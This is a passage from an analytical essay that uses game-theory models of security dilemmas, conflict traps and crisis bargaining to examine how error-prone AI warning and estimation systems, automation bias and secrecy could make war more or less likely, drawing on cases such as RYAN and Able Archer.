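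As of early December 2026, no inspector general appears to have published a finding about the ship. The nearest thing to an official assessment is an October review of how the Pentagon supervises AI in general, by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. The office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to Oliverio (2026) in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. Officials also told the auditors that AI projects do not always closely follow the Pentagon's own guidelines, as Eisner (2026) reports in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. The projects the GAO surveyed included tools for recognising targets and seeing through camouflage.

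These findings don't confirm CNN's account, but they make it more plausible, because thin supervision would let such a report through. CNN's sources also said that comparable errors had happened before. If so, the ship case was one of several false alarms and drew attention because it went so far. Outsiders can't calculate a false alarm rate from this, because they don't know how many other errors there were or how many correct reports analysts produced in the same way.

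### Rare threats and second opinions

Nuclear components are a very rare cargo, and rarity makes alarms less reliable. In an invented example, 1 ship in 1,000 carries them. A tool detects 90% of those ships and wrongly flags 1% of the others, a much lower false alarm rate than Borland's warning system has.

| | Ships | Flagged once | Flagged again by an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying nuclear components | 100 | 90 | 81 |
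| Not carrying them | 99,900 | 999 | 10 |
| Total flagged | | 1,089 | 91 |
| Share of flagged ships that carry them | | 8% | 89% |

After one alarm, the chance that the ship is carrying nuclear components is about 8%. A navy that boarded every flagged ship would find no such components on about eleven out of twelve. The chance is low mainly because few ships carry them to begin with. Statisticians call this starting share the *base rate*. If earlier intelligence had already narrowed the search to a group in which 1 ship in 50 carried such components, the same alarm would raise the chance to about 65%.

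Suppose a second analyst then examines each flagged ship with equal skill, using other evidence and without seeing the first result. This analyst clears nearly all of the 999 harmless ones, and the chance that a ship flagged by both analysts is carrying nuclear components rises to about 89%. But 19 of the 100 real shipments now get through, compared with 10 before.

A second pass that only rewrites the first adds no evidence. It flags the same 1,089 ships, and the chance stays at 8%. According to CNN, this happened with the Chinese ship, where the second use of AI changed the layout of the finding but not the evidence.

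The new layout may even have done harm. As ynet points out, military decision-makers are used to treating reports in that format as reliable. A commander who assumes that the normal process wrongly flags only 1 harmless ship in 10,000 would conclude from the same report that there is a 90% chance of nuclear cargo. The arithmetic would be correct, but it would use the error rate of a process that the analyst had not followed.

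Independent checks are hard to achieve. Two analysts who ask the same chatbot are likely to get the same wrong answer, and so are two chatbots that rely on the same faulty database. If the second check repeats the first one's mistake for half of the wrongly flagged ships, the chance that a twice-flagged ship is carrying nuclear components drops from 89% to 14%. Governments therefore need to know how often the second check is wrong when the first is wrong, which can't be determined from the second check's overall accuracy.

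The fixed error rates in the table also make a chatbot look better than it is. If a program only has to sort ships into two groups, engineers can test it on thousands of known cases and count its mistakes. But when an analyst asks a chatbot an open question about one ship, the answer may depend on the wording and on which documents the system retrieves, so the chatbot may have no stable false alarm rate. Schuler notes, following CNN, that different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different systems and safety procedures, and have no single standard for verifying what AI produces.

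Independent checks also help in the security dilemma. Suppose Borland installs two systems that err independently, each with a 10% error rate, and strikes only if both sound the alarm. The false alarm rate falls to 1% and the miss rate rises to 19%. Borland's payoff rises from 0.835 to 0.858 and Arland's from 0.430 to 0.673. However, Borland must wait for the second reading, and it may not have time if missiles are already in flight. Waiting is much less risky with a cargo ship, and officials eventually used the time they had.

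### Whether people check the machine

Many governments count on a human to catch an AI's errors. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima in 2024 that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising the use of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* welcomes that non-binding agreement but warns that it draws attention away from a harder problem, which is that AI elsewhere in the command system may give leaders false confidence in the information they use to decide. A president who keeps sole control of the launch order can still base it on an AI's misreading.

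*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The opposite tendency, *algorithm aversion*, is to reject a machine's advice even when it is good. Both change the error rates in the model, because automation bias lets false alarms affect the decision and algorithm aversion turns correct alarms into misses.

The largest experiment on this in a security setting is Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They recruited 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an adversary. They gave an answer, received a suggestion from either a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answer. The researchers wanted to know how often people switched to the suggested answer, and whether this depended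 on how much they knew about AI.

In the study, people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it, people with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task, people's confidence in themselves and the researchers' description of the AI also affected how much people relied on it.

The participants were members of the public who faced no consequences for a mistake. Intelligence officers are trained, work with colleagues and have careers to protect, and a wrong answer about a real aircraft can kill people. Even so, the shape of the curve is worrying for an organisation that quickly gives chatbots to millions of staff, since many of them will soon know a little about AI and few will know a lot.

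Other experiments suggest that neither official status nor training fully determines how people respond to an algorithm's advice. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. People were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. In an earlier experiment, participants followed advice more readily when it fitted a stereotype about the person concerned, but the civil servants did not show this pattern. If something similar happened in a crisis, officers who already thought badly of a rival would be the least likely to question an alarm about that rival.

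In a newer trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose. All of them had taken 20 hours of training in AI, which covered how to evaluate its output critically. Half received sound advice from a chatbot, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. All were free to ignore the advice. Average diagnostic scores were about 85% in the first group and 73% in the second. The trial was small, and diagnosis differs from interpreting a rival state's behaviour, but the doctors given faulty advice were in a similar position to the analyst with the cargo manifest, who was also a trained professional working alone with a fluent and mistaken chatbot.

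Automation bias can undo the peaceful result at high false alarm rates. With a false alarm rate of 45%, Borland should ignore its alarms. Suppose that it usually does, but that with some probability *b* its leaders accept the alarm unchecked and strike. Arland's payoffs become:

- from staying peaceful: 0.7 − 2.7 × 0.45 × *b*
- from attacking: 0.45 × (1 − 0.9*b*)

Staying peaceful is the better choice only while *b* is below about 31%. So Borland's leaders can be sensible two times out of three and still frighten a normal Arland into attacking. They would also have to convince Arland that they are sensible, which is harder than being sensible.

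Human doubt has prevented disaster before, as when a Soviet officer in 1983 judged a satellite warning of American missiles to be false. The officials who stopped the boarding also acted as a human check should, but only after the aircraft had taken off, and the analyst, who was the first human check, had let the error through. A modeller should count a human check only if that person re-examines the evidence, because people can sign a report without doing so.

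### Errors that AI could catch

A warning system should be compared with the people and older equipment it would assist, which also misread things. In December 2024 the US cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 fighter in the Middle East after mistaking it for an anti-ship missile from the Houthis, the Yemeni rebel group that had just fired drones and cruise missiles at the fleet. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* recounts the Navy's investigation, which found that a cascade of problems led to the mistake. During a real attack the base rate of hostile objects is high, so a false alarm is easy to believe.

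People also lose information they already have. A missile strike on an Iranian school in late February 2026 killed an estimated 120 children. This is apparently the Minab strike in the senators' letter, where the suspected cause is an AI platform with old data. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays a *Los Angeles Times* account of the investigation, which found two central failures. The military had missed an intelligence analyst's note identifying the building as a school, and its computer systems did not share information. Software that searches every database for a reason not to strike could have found that note. But the military was using AI to select targets on a large scale in this war, and that clearly didn't ensure that anyone used it to look for mistakes.

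AI can also find hostile activity that people overlook. Fortune (2024) describes a Silicon Valley firm that used AI to analyse unclassified data on Chinese fentanyl trafficking for US intelligence, with results that far exceeded those of human analysts alone. The case is good evidence of a lower miss rate but weaker evidence about false alarms, because a longer list of suspects may also contain more innocent people.

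Such a tool would help most in the security dilemma. After Arland's troop movements in April, Borland's 25% estimate of an invasion was enough to make both states attack. If Borland has the system, with error rates of 10%, a "harmless" reading lowers its estimate from 25% to under 4%, and it stays peaceful. Arland, which still puts the chance that Borland is bad at 10%, does best by staying peaceful too. Two normal states that were certain to fight now have a 90% chance of peace.

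At the lower level of mistrust, where Borland's estimate starts at 10%, the same software raises the chance of war between two normal states from zero to 10%. Software with the same error rates can therefore be valuable between enemies and harmful between states that largely trust each other. In both cases, Arland's choice depends on what it believes about Borland's software. If Arland thinks the false alarm rate is 30% when it is really 10%, it will attack even though a peaceful move would probably have worked. At the higher level of mistrust, Arland will also attack if it doesn't know the software exists, because it expects Borland to attack in any case.

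## Working out what each side knows of the other's errors

So far Arland and Borland have met only once, so it didn't matter whether Arland learned how Borland's software had read its act. But real rivals meet repeatedly. If Borland misreads a harmless act in April and puts its forces on alert in May, Arland has to decide what the alert means, and its answer depends heavily on whether it knows about the April mistake.

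Acemoglu and Wolitzky model a security dilemma that repeats many times. They conclude that when two states want peace, lasting conflict between them comes from misunderstanding, in which a state doesn't know how its rival has read its acts. Misperception alone need not cause lasting conflict.

### How the repeated game works

Arland moves first in odd rounds and Borland in even rounds. Each round has three steps:

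1. The first state acts peacefully or with hostility.
2. The second state gets a reading of that act. The reading is always right about hostile acts, but in this example it shows a peaceful act as hostile 10% of the time.
3. The second state chooses its own act.

A hostile act here must be something both states can survive, such as a mobilisation or a cyber intrusion, because a full-scale war would end the game. A state's type never changes, and a bad state is hostile every time. Each state remembers all its readings and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Since a hostile act never looks peaceful, one peaceful reading proves that the rival is normal.

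Acemoglu and Wolitzky also assume that each state cares only about the current round, so it never tries a peaceful act just to see what happens. For simplicity, the state that moves first doesn't observe the reply, so it learns about its rival only when the rival next moves first.

The payoffs are the same as before (*g* = 0.5 and *l* = 2), and each state initially believes there is a 10% chance that the other is bad. For a state that moves first and thinks its rival is bad with probability *p*, staying peaceful is worth 0.7 − 2.7*p*. Hostility is worth 0, because the rival will recognise it and respond in kind. The first state therefore stays peaceful as long as *p* is below about 26%.

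### One harmless act, misread

Suppose that both states are normal and that readings are private, so neither state can see what the other's system reported.

In round 1, Arland stays peaceful, but Borland's system reads the act as hostile. Of 100 possible Arlands, all 10 bad ones would produce that reading, and so would 9 of the 90 normal ones. Borland's estimate that Arland is bad therefore rises from 10% to 53%. Arland notices nothing, and its own estimate stays at 10%.

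In round 2, Borland moves first. Its estimate is far above 26%, so it acts with hostility, and Arland reads this correctly. To Arland the act looks unprovoked, but Arland is not naive. It knows that Borland may have misread it, and that its own system may be wrong now. It works through the possibilities:

| Possible Borlands | Number | Number that would give Arland a hostile reading |
|---|---|---|
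| Bad | 10 | 10 |
| Normal, but misread Arland in round 1 and is now afraid | 9 | 9 |
| Normal, and read Arland correctly | 81 | 8, through Arland's own misreading |
| Total | 100 | 27 |

Ten of the 27 are bad, so Arland's estimate that Borland is bad rises to 37%. Arland gives a one-in-three chance to the true explanation, that Borland is normal and misread Arland, which is too low to keep Arland peaceful.

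In round 3, Arland moves first and is hostile. A normal Arland and a bad one would both be hostile by now, so Borland learns nothing from this and its estimate stays at 53%. The same thing happens in every later round. Acemoglu and Wolitzky call this a *conflict trap*. Two states that want peace are hostile to each other forever because of one false reading, although each has reasoned correctly from what it knows.

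Now suppose Arland can see that Borland misread its act in round 1. Arland then knows that Borland will be hostile in round 2 whatever Borland's type, so it learns nothing new from the hostile act. It still has to defend itself in that round, but its estimate stays at 10%. In round 3 Arland stays peaceful, and Borland has a 90% chance of reading the act correctly and learning that Arland is normal. If Borland misreads this act too, Arland can see the error and tries again in round 5.

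| Estimate that the rival is bad | Private: Borland's | Private: Arland's | Shared: Borland's | Shared: Arland's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| After round 1 | 53% | 10% | 53% | 10% |
| After round 2 | 53% | 37% | 53% | 10% |
| After round 3, if Borland reads Arland correctly | 53% | 37% | 0% | 10% |

Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that when both sides can see every reading, two normal states will eventually settle into peace, however unlucky their start. This holds even if Borland doesn't know that its reading was false, because Arland knows what it actually did and can recognise the error once it knows what Borland saw.

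Initial trust also matters. If each state starts out believing there is a 4% chance that the other is bad, the misreading in round 1 still frightens Borland, whose estimate rises to 29%. But Arland's estimate rises only to 18% after round 2, so Arland stays peaceful in round 3 and the quarrel can end.

The trap also depends on the assumption that states don't look ahead. In a two-round model described by Acemoglu and Wolitzky, Kydd found that a peaceful first step can be worth the risk even when mistrust is too high for peace in a single round, because a normal rival can reciprocate in the second. A patient Arland might reason the same way and accept some losses to escape the trap.

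### Why rarer errors may not bring peace

Kydd's claim that tragic conflicts are rare, especially when information is good, partly holds in the conflict trap. In this example, a permanent trap can start only in round 1, because once Borland correctly reads one peaceful act, it knows that Arland is normal. Cutting the error rate from 10% to 1% would therefore cut the chance of such a trap from 10% to 1%.

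The result changes when states have short memories. In *Cycles of Conflict*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2014) studied groups whose members know only how the other side last behaved towards them. This could describe a new government that knows relations are bad but not how the quarrel began. They cite Colombia, where Liberals and Conservatives fought a series of civil wars from 1851, separated by periods of peace.

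When states have such a short memory, a hostile reading in round 1 still suggests a 53% chance that the rival is bad. By round 2, an accident has had two chances to start the conflict, so the same reading suggests only a 37% chance. The figure falls to 29% in round 3 and 24% in round 4, which is below the limit of 26%. The state that moves first in round 5 therefore tries peace whatever it last saw. If both states are normal, peace resumes and lasts until the next misreading, which creates a *conflict cycle*.

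More accurate systems make accidents rarer but each one more damaging. If a system wrongly flags only 1% of peaceful acts, its first hostile reading raises the estimate to 92%, and both sides take much longer to suspect a mistake. Applying Acemoglu and Wolitzky's formulas to two normal states gives the following figures.

| Share of peaceful acts misread | Rounds between fresh starts | Share of rounds with hostility |
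|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 23% |
| 1% | 26 | 12% |
| 0.1% | 253 | 12% |

Cutting the error rate from 10% to 1% halves the amount of conflict, but another tenfold cut reduces it very little. So Kydd's claim fails for states with short memories that meet repeatedly. Tragic conflict between them disappears only if both the error rate and initial mistrust fall towards zero.

The cycles are regularly timed because the model assumes that everyone can count the rounds. In a version without this assumption, they are irregular. Colombia's history fits the model but could also fit other explanations. Acemoglu and Wolitzky also cite research on Croatian villages that happened to receive Serbian radio. Villagers who heard nationalist programmes made for Serbian listeners voted more for extreme Croatian nationalists. This is better evidence that signals not meant for the other side can increase distrust,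 although it concerns voters rather than governments.

### When the errors are inside secret AI systems

Acemoglu and Wolitzky did not write about AI, so applying their model to military AI is an inference. But the model suggests that secrecy matters as much as accuracy. Borland will normally classify its warning system's readings, so Arland won't see the errors and can't tell which of its own acts it needs to explain. The mistaken report about the Chinese ship did not become public for months. If Chinese radar operators had seen the American aircraft take off, they could hardly have guessed that a chatbot had misread a cargo manifest.

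Some AI systems are also opaque to their owners. Borland's officers may be unable to work out which of Arland's acts set off an alarm, so they couldn't ask Arland about it. Replacing models every few weeks could make a state forget past incidents sooner, as a change of government can. But software can keep exact logs, and a state that checked its old readings might discover that it had started a quarrel itself.

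An error could grow if both states use AI and each system responds to the other state's behaviour. In an invented example, each government sets its forces' readiness according to its system's alert score. Borland's score rises by 0.8 points for every point of extra readiness its system detects in Arland, and Arland's rises by 1.1 points for every point detected in Borland. A one-point false alarm in Borland therefore raises Arland's score by 1.1 points, which raises Borland's by another 0.88, and so on. Each round adds less than the last, so the scores eventually level off, but the total rise in Borland's is about eight times the original error.

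Then Arland updates its software, and its rate rises from 1.1 to 1.3. Each trip around the loop now multiplies the alert by 1.04, so the alert keeps growing until someone steps in. Whether the loop is stable depends on the product of the two rates, and each state knows only its own rate. Borland could test its system on recorded data for years and find nothing wrong.

The systems can also mistake reactions for new evidence. After the misreading in round 1, Borland's estimate is 53%. Suppose Borland raises its alert and Arland responds by raising its own. If Arland would respond this way whatever its intentions, the response gives Borland no new evidence, and the estimate should stay at 53%. Software that treats the response as an independent hostile reading would raise the estimate to 92%. To avoid this, a system needs data on what its own side has been doing, which armed forces often keep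 secret from their own analysts.

### The Soviet RYAN programme

A Soviet warning programme of the 1980s had several of these problems. In May 1981, Soviet leaders secretly ordered the KGB, their main intelligence service, to watch for signs that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. The programme was called RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, shows how it operated, using files from the Stasi, the East German security service that worked with the KGB.

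In February 1983, KGB officers in London received instructions to check how much blood the blood banks held and to watch the heads of churches and banks, as well as the people who would make nuclear decisions. By 1986 the KGB had a catalogue of 292 indicators, including some about the White House car park. The Stasi reported that it could cover 226 of them, to varying degrees.

With so many indicators, some will appear by chance. If each of the 292 independently had a 2% chance of appearing in an ordinary month, about six would appear in an average month, and a month with none would occur only once in 30 years. Headquarters could interpret such reports only if it knew how many indicators to expect in an ordinary month.

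According to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a special KGB unit ran a computer model to measure the "correlation of forces", the Soviet term for the overall balance of power. The model was supposed to warn when the Soviet Union had become so weak relative to the United States that a pre-emptive attack might be justified. Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program* quotes the Board's figure of more than 40,000 weighted elements in the model's database. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who spied for Britain, described a similar model at the Soviet Defence Ministry that gave numbers and weights to military, economic and psychological factors.

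In security dilemma terms, the program estimated how dangerous it would be to wait. People had chosen the weights, though the result may have looked objective.

The collection orders also biased the reports. Gordievsky said officers abroad had to report alarming information even when they doubted it. Moscow was then alarmed by what it received and demanded more, which he called a "vicious circle". An officer who must pass on every suspicious sign has a high false alarm rate, and headquarters will overreact if it treats his reports as his considered judgement. A hundred such reports are much weaker evidence than they appear, because all the officers are following the same orders.

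Some officials recognised the danger. In August 1984 Lev Shapkin, a deputy director of KGB foreign intelligence, told his East German counterpart Markus Wolf that they needed more precise indicators and must avoid being deceived. Wolf wanted constant checks on whether events amounted to a crisis, and doubted Soviet skill with computers. In his essay for the collection, Nate Jones argues that the full catalogue makes RYAN look more rational than earlier accounts did. For example, its watchers had identified the aircraft from which an American president would direct a nuclear war.

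### Able Archer and what the West knew

In early November 1983, NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in which its headquarters practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. That year, the exercise used a new message format, and participants wore protective suits and moved to an alternate war headquarters. In the larger series of exercises that autumn, 16,000 American troops flew to Europe under radio silence. All of this resembles items in the RYAN catalogue. But the surviving catalogue dates from after the exercise, so we can't tell from it which signs Soviet officers were counting that week.

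According to the Advisory Board, which reported to the American president, the Soviet reaction was unprecedented for this exercise. Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert, and the KGB and military intelligence asked their officers in the West to look for signs of an attack. Gordievsky recalled urgent telegrams on 8 or 9 November that wrongly reported an alert at American bases and listed the countdown to a first strike as one possible explanation.

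American officials did not see the full extent of this reaction until long after the exercise. Even then, most did not believe the fear was real. British diplomats were worried and raised the matter in Washington, where a State Department intelligence officer prepared a sceptical briefing meant to "discourage the British". In estimates from May and August 1984, American intelligence analysts treated Soviet talk of war as propaganda and concluded that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict.

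Robert McFarlane, President Reagan's national security adviser, found it hard to believe that the Soviets could fear an American strike, because he knew how preposterous the idea was. He also wondered why, if they were afraid, they hadn't said so through diplomats. This is the kind of misunderstanding in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, because McFarlane knew what his own government intended but had to guess what Moscow saw.

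The Board criticised the estimates for offering a single confident answer. It wanted analysts to set out each plausible explanation and say how likely it was and how dangerous it would be to reject it wrongly. Even if propaganda was the most likely explanation in 1984, wrongly dismissing real fear was much riskier than mistaking propaganda for fear.

Historians still disagree about how close the two sides came to war. Some consider Able Archer the most dangerous moment of the Cold War after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The Board thought the fear was real and that the United States might have put relations "on a hair trigger". A CIA study (1997) also judged that genuine fear was closer to the truth than disinformation. The Soviet Union had taken expensive precautions, such as extending soldiers' service and no longer sending military transport to help with the harvest. CIA director William Casey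 argued in June 1984 that the cost of these precautions made Soviet expressions of concern more believable.

Others see much less danger. According to the 1984 estimates, only selected Soviet air units had gone on alert, and there was no sign of force-wide combat readiness. Moscow also had a motive to exaggerate, because talk of war encouraged Western protests against new American missiles in Europe. Most of the Stasi files released on RYAN don't deal with Able Archer, and Schaefer and colleagues note that many of them read like bureaucratic exercises. RYAN carried on into 1989, when relations had greatly improved, so its existence is weak evidence of how frightened Soviet leaders were in any particular month.

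Part of the disagreement comes from treating two questions as one. There is fairly strong evidence that some Soviet leaders feared an American attack in the early 1980s, but much weaker evidence that they came close to launching their own in November 1983. Jones did not have access to any RYAN reports from that month.

The American officers running the exercise didn't add to the danger, however great it was. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board praised them for doing nothing when they had evidence of unusual Soviet alerts, but noted that they relied on instinct, without guidance about what the alerts might mean. A modern AI system might have spotted the armed Soviet fighters within minutes. Unless it also identified them as a response to NATO's own exercise, its commanders would have been in Arland's position in round 2, with an accurate report of a hostile act but without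 knowing about the misreading behind it.

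## Testing whether better information prevents war

So far, fear has caused all the trouble between Arland and Borland. But Arland also wants the river port, and two states can go to war over a port even if neither fears a surprise attack. Crisis bargaining depends on how a war would end and what each side would lose, and a defence ministry could ask an AI system to estimate both. Perfect estimates would prevent many wars, but imperfect ones can either prevent a war or cause one, depending on what the states believed beforehand.

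### Why there is usually a deal to make

Fearon treats war as a costly lottery in which the winner takes everything in dispute and both sides bear the costs of fighting. Suppose the port is worth 1, Arland would win a war with probability *p*, and war would cost each state 0.1. Because these costs are measured relative to the value of the port, a state that cares little about the port has a high cost of war even if it expects few casualties.

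On average, a war gives Arland *p* − 0.1 and Borland (1 − *p*) − 0.1. Arland should therefore accept any share of the port above *p* − 0.1, and Borland should be willing to give up any share below *p* + 0.1. The shares between those limits, which both states prefer to war, form the *bargaining range*. If Arland would win 60% of the time, the range runs from 0.5 to 0.7. Its width is always 0.2, the combined loss the two states avoid by not fighting.

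The argument depends on three assumptions. First, there must be a true probability of victory, even if the states disagree about it. Second, leaders must not prefer an all-or-nothing gamble to a safe share, though Fearon suggests Hitler as a possible exception. Third, the states must be able to divide what they want or compensate each other for it. Arland and Borland could split the port's revenue, for example. The United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war. Fearon thinks that few disputes are truly indivisible, though domestic politics can make a compromise impossible.

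Besides private information, Fearon accepts one other main reason why states fail to reach such a deal. They may be unable to trust each other to keep it, especially when power is shifting between them. AI estimates might solve the private information problem.

### A gamble on a weak opponent

Suppose Arland knows how strong it is and Borland does not. A weak Arland would win a war with probability 0.3, and a strong one with probability 0.6. After subtracting the cost of fighting, war is worth 0.2 to a weak Arland and 0.5 to a strong one. Borland makes a single offer, which Arland accepts or answers with war. Only two offers make sense:

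- **Offer 0.5, the safe choice.** Both types accept, and Borland keeps 0.5.
- **Offer 0.2, the gamble.** A weak Arland accepts, and Borland keeps 0.8. A strong Arland fights, which leaves Borland with 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 on average.

If *q* is the chance that Arland is strong, the gamble is worth 0.8 × (1 − *q*) + 0.3 × *q*, or 0.8 − 0.5*q*. That is more than 0.5 whenever *q* is below 60%. So Borland gambles if it thinks the chance that Arland is strong is below 60%, and concedes enough to secure peace if it thinks the chance is higher.

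Cheap talk won't separate a strong Arland from a weak one, because a weak Arland would gain 0.3 by being believed to be strong. A costly signal might separate them.

Borland now buys an AI system that estimates Arland's strength and is right 80% of the time about both types.

| | Arland is strong with probability 50% | Arland is strong with probability 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Borland's offer without AI | 0.2 | 0.5 |
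| **Risk of war without AI** | **50%** | **0%** |
| Chance that Arland is strong after a "strong" estimate | 80% | 90% |
| Borland's offer after a "strong" estimate | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that Arland is strong after a "weak" estimate | 20% | 37% |
| Borland's offer after a "weak" estimate | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| **Risk of war with AI** | **10%** | **14%** |

When the chance that Arland is strong is 50%, Borland would have gambled on a low offer even without the AI. The AI correctly identifies a strong Arland 80% of the time, and Borland then makes a better offer. War happens only when Arland is strong and the AI classifies it as weak, which is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10% of the time.

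When the chance that Arland is strong is 70%, Borland would play safe without the AI. An estimate of "weak" makes Borland confident enough to gamble. In 14 of every 100 cases, Arland is strong but the AI's estimate is "weak", so Borland gambles and war follows. None of these 14 wars would have happened without the AI.

Borland would still want the system. In the 70% case, its average payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.544 because it concedes less to most weak Arlands. A weak Arland's average payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.26. As with the warning system in the security dilemma, a state's interest in buying a tool is a poor guide to whether the tool is safe.

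More accuracy helps only after a certain point.

| Accuracy of the estimate | Risk of war at 50% | Risk of war at 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 50% | 0% |
| 65% | 17.5% | 24.5% |
| 80% | 10% | 14% |
| 90% | 5% | 7% |
| 99% | 0.5% | 0.7% |

At 55% accuracy, the estimates are too poor to change Borland's offer. In the 70% case, the danger is greatest when accuracy is just above 61%, where the estimates first become good enough for Borland to act on.

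The dangerous error here is false reassurance, which leads Borland to offer too little, whereas in the security dilemma it was a false alarm, which led Borland to attack. If the AI misclassified only 5% of strong Arlands as weak, but 35% of weak ones as strong, the risk of war in the 70% case would fall from 14% to 3.5%, and Borland's own payoff would rise slightly. A ministry that uses one system both to warn of attack and to plan negotiations may therefore need to set it differently for each job.

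This result does not depend on having only two types of opponent. In *Learning to Fight*, Fey (2015) studied a state that makes an offer when its own chance of victory could be anything from 0 to 100%. Before making the offer, the state receives one piece of good or bad news, which might come from a skirmish, a spy or a war game. If war costs the two sides 0.2 in total, the risk of war under Fey's formulas is 80% without news, 84% after bad news and 67% after good news. Bad news leads the state to offer more, but it also means the rival is more likely to be strong and to want even more than that.

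Good and bad news are equally likely in that case, so the average risk falls to about 76%. This result is milder than the port example at 70%, where the average risk rises. Fey also shows that the risk of war falls to zero with enough news. But for any fixed number of reports, the news can make war more likely if the costs of war are low enough. A second round of offers doesn't change this, because in his model every type of opponent refuses the first offer and waits for the second.

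### Learning one's own strength in secret

The port example assumes that Arland knows how strong it is. Real governments often have to find out, through exercises, weapons tests or studies of how much war their voters would tolerate. One purpose of Russia's Zapad exercises in 1999 was to assess how aggressive its foreign policy should be, according to Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa (2026), in *Learning When to Fight*. Their model adds such learning to crisis bargaining:

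1. Neither state knows how strong the receiver is.
2. The receiver may pay to find out. The proposer can't see whether it has done so, or what it has learned.
3. The proposer makes one offer.
4. The receiver accepts or fights.

Suppose Arland's chance of winning could be anything from 0.3 to 0.6, with every value equally likely, and war still costs each side 0.1. On average, war is worth 0.35 to Arland. If Borland thinks Arland has not investigated, it offers 0.35, which is just enough for an uninformed Arland to accept.

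That offer gives Arland the strongest possible reason to investigate. Arland is indifferent between accepting and fighting, so almost anything it learns could change its decision. Gibilisco and colleagues show that, in general, the best offer to an uninformed state is also the one that makes information most valuable to it. Here, the information is worth 0.0375. If Borland instead believes that Arland has investigated, its best offer is 0.40, to reduce the risk of refusal. With this better offer, the information is worth only about 0.017.

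Arland always investigates if doing so costs less than 0.017. If it costs more than 0.0375, Arland never investigates, and there is no war. Between those limits, neither state can behave predictably. Borland would offer 0.40 if Arland were certain to investigate, but investigating would then no longer be worthwhile. If Arland were certain not to investigate, Borland would offer 0.35, and Arland would do better by investigating. In equilibrium, Arland investigates some of the time and Borland offers an amount between 0.35 and 0.40.

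| Cost of learning | Chance that Arland learns | Borland's offer | Risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 100% | 0.400 | 33% |
| 0.025 | 93% | 0.378 | 38% |
| 0.035 | 87% | 0.355 | 42% |
| 0.040 | 0% | 0.350 | 0% |

War is most likely when learning has a moderate cost, even though Arland learns less often than it would at a low cost. As the cost rises, Borland has less reason to expect an informed opponent, so it offers less. If Arland has investigated and found that it is strong, it is then more likely to refuse. In this version of the model, the effect of the smaller offers on the risk of war always outweighs the effect of less frequent learning.

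This mechanism requires uncertainty about Arland's strength to be small compared with the costs of war. When uncertainty is large, Borland stops trying to satisfy every informed Arland and offers an informed Arland less than it would offer an uninformed one. If Borland mistakenly makes this lower offer to an Arland that has not investigated, Arland refuses it because it is below Arland's average value for war, and Borland has started a war by accident. Learning can keep the peace in these conditions, because a weak Arland discovers that it should accept.

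The risk of war is still highest at moderate learning costs, but sometimes only slightly. If war costs each state 0.05 in the port example, the risk is 67% when the learning cost is low. As the learning cost rises, the risk peaks at about 68% when Arland first begins to skip learning, then falls to about 48% before dropping to zero.

Gibilisco and colleagues do not discuss AI, so what follows is inference. AI could make it much cheaper for a state to study its own forces, for instance by running thousands of simulated battles on its real maintenance and training records. In the example, cutting the cost of learning from 0.040 to 0.035 would raise the risk of war from zero to 42%. Cutting the cost further to 0.010 would reduce the risk to 33%, and cuts beyond that would not reduce it any more. Making it cheaper for states to learn about their own forces could therefore cause wars even if the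 software never made a mistake.

Those figures are unreliable as a forecast because only one state can learn in this model and nobody knows how large the real costs are. The results also depend on timing. If Borland could make a firm offer before Arland decided whether to investigate, as might happen at a planned summit, it could sometimes offer enough that Arland would have no reason to investigate. Gibilisco and colleagues think a real crisis is usually too fluid for that kind of offer.

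They cite one historical study that fits their account. In the fifteenth century, uncertainty about how well cannon worked seems to have contributed to conflict, and later demonstrations in battle reduced that uncertainty. The study supports a link between a new weapon, uncertainty about strength and war, but provides little evidence about secret learning.

A leader also has to rely on other people to report what the state has learned. *War as an Internal Information Problem* (Davis 2021, preliminary draft) models an intelligence agency that values victory more than the leader does. If the state is hopelessly weak, the agency says so, because it doesn't want to lose a war. But if the state is only moderately strong, the agency reports that it is very strong. The leader can't tell whether the state is moderately or very strong, and may offer too little to a rival that knows the truth. The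 rival then fights. Software that read the army's records directly might bypass the agency, but it might also repeat the agency's bias if the agency chose the records.

### Uncertainty about strength and uncertainty about costs

The example so far involves two kinds of information. Arland's chance of winning is what economists call a *common value*: it affects both states, because a stronger Arland means a weaker position for Borland. The losses Arland would suffer by fighting, and how much its people are willing to endure for the port, are *private values* because they affect only Arland's own payoff from war.

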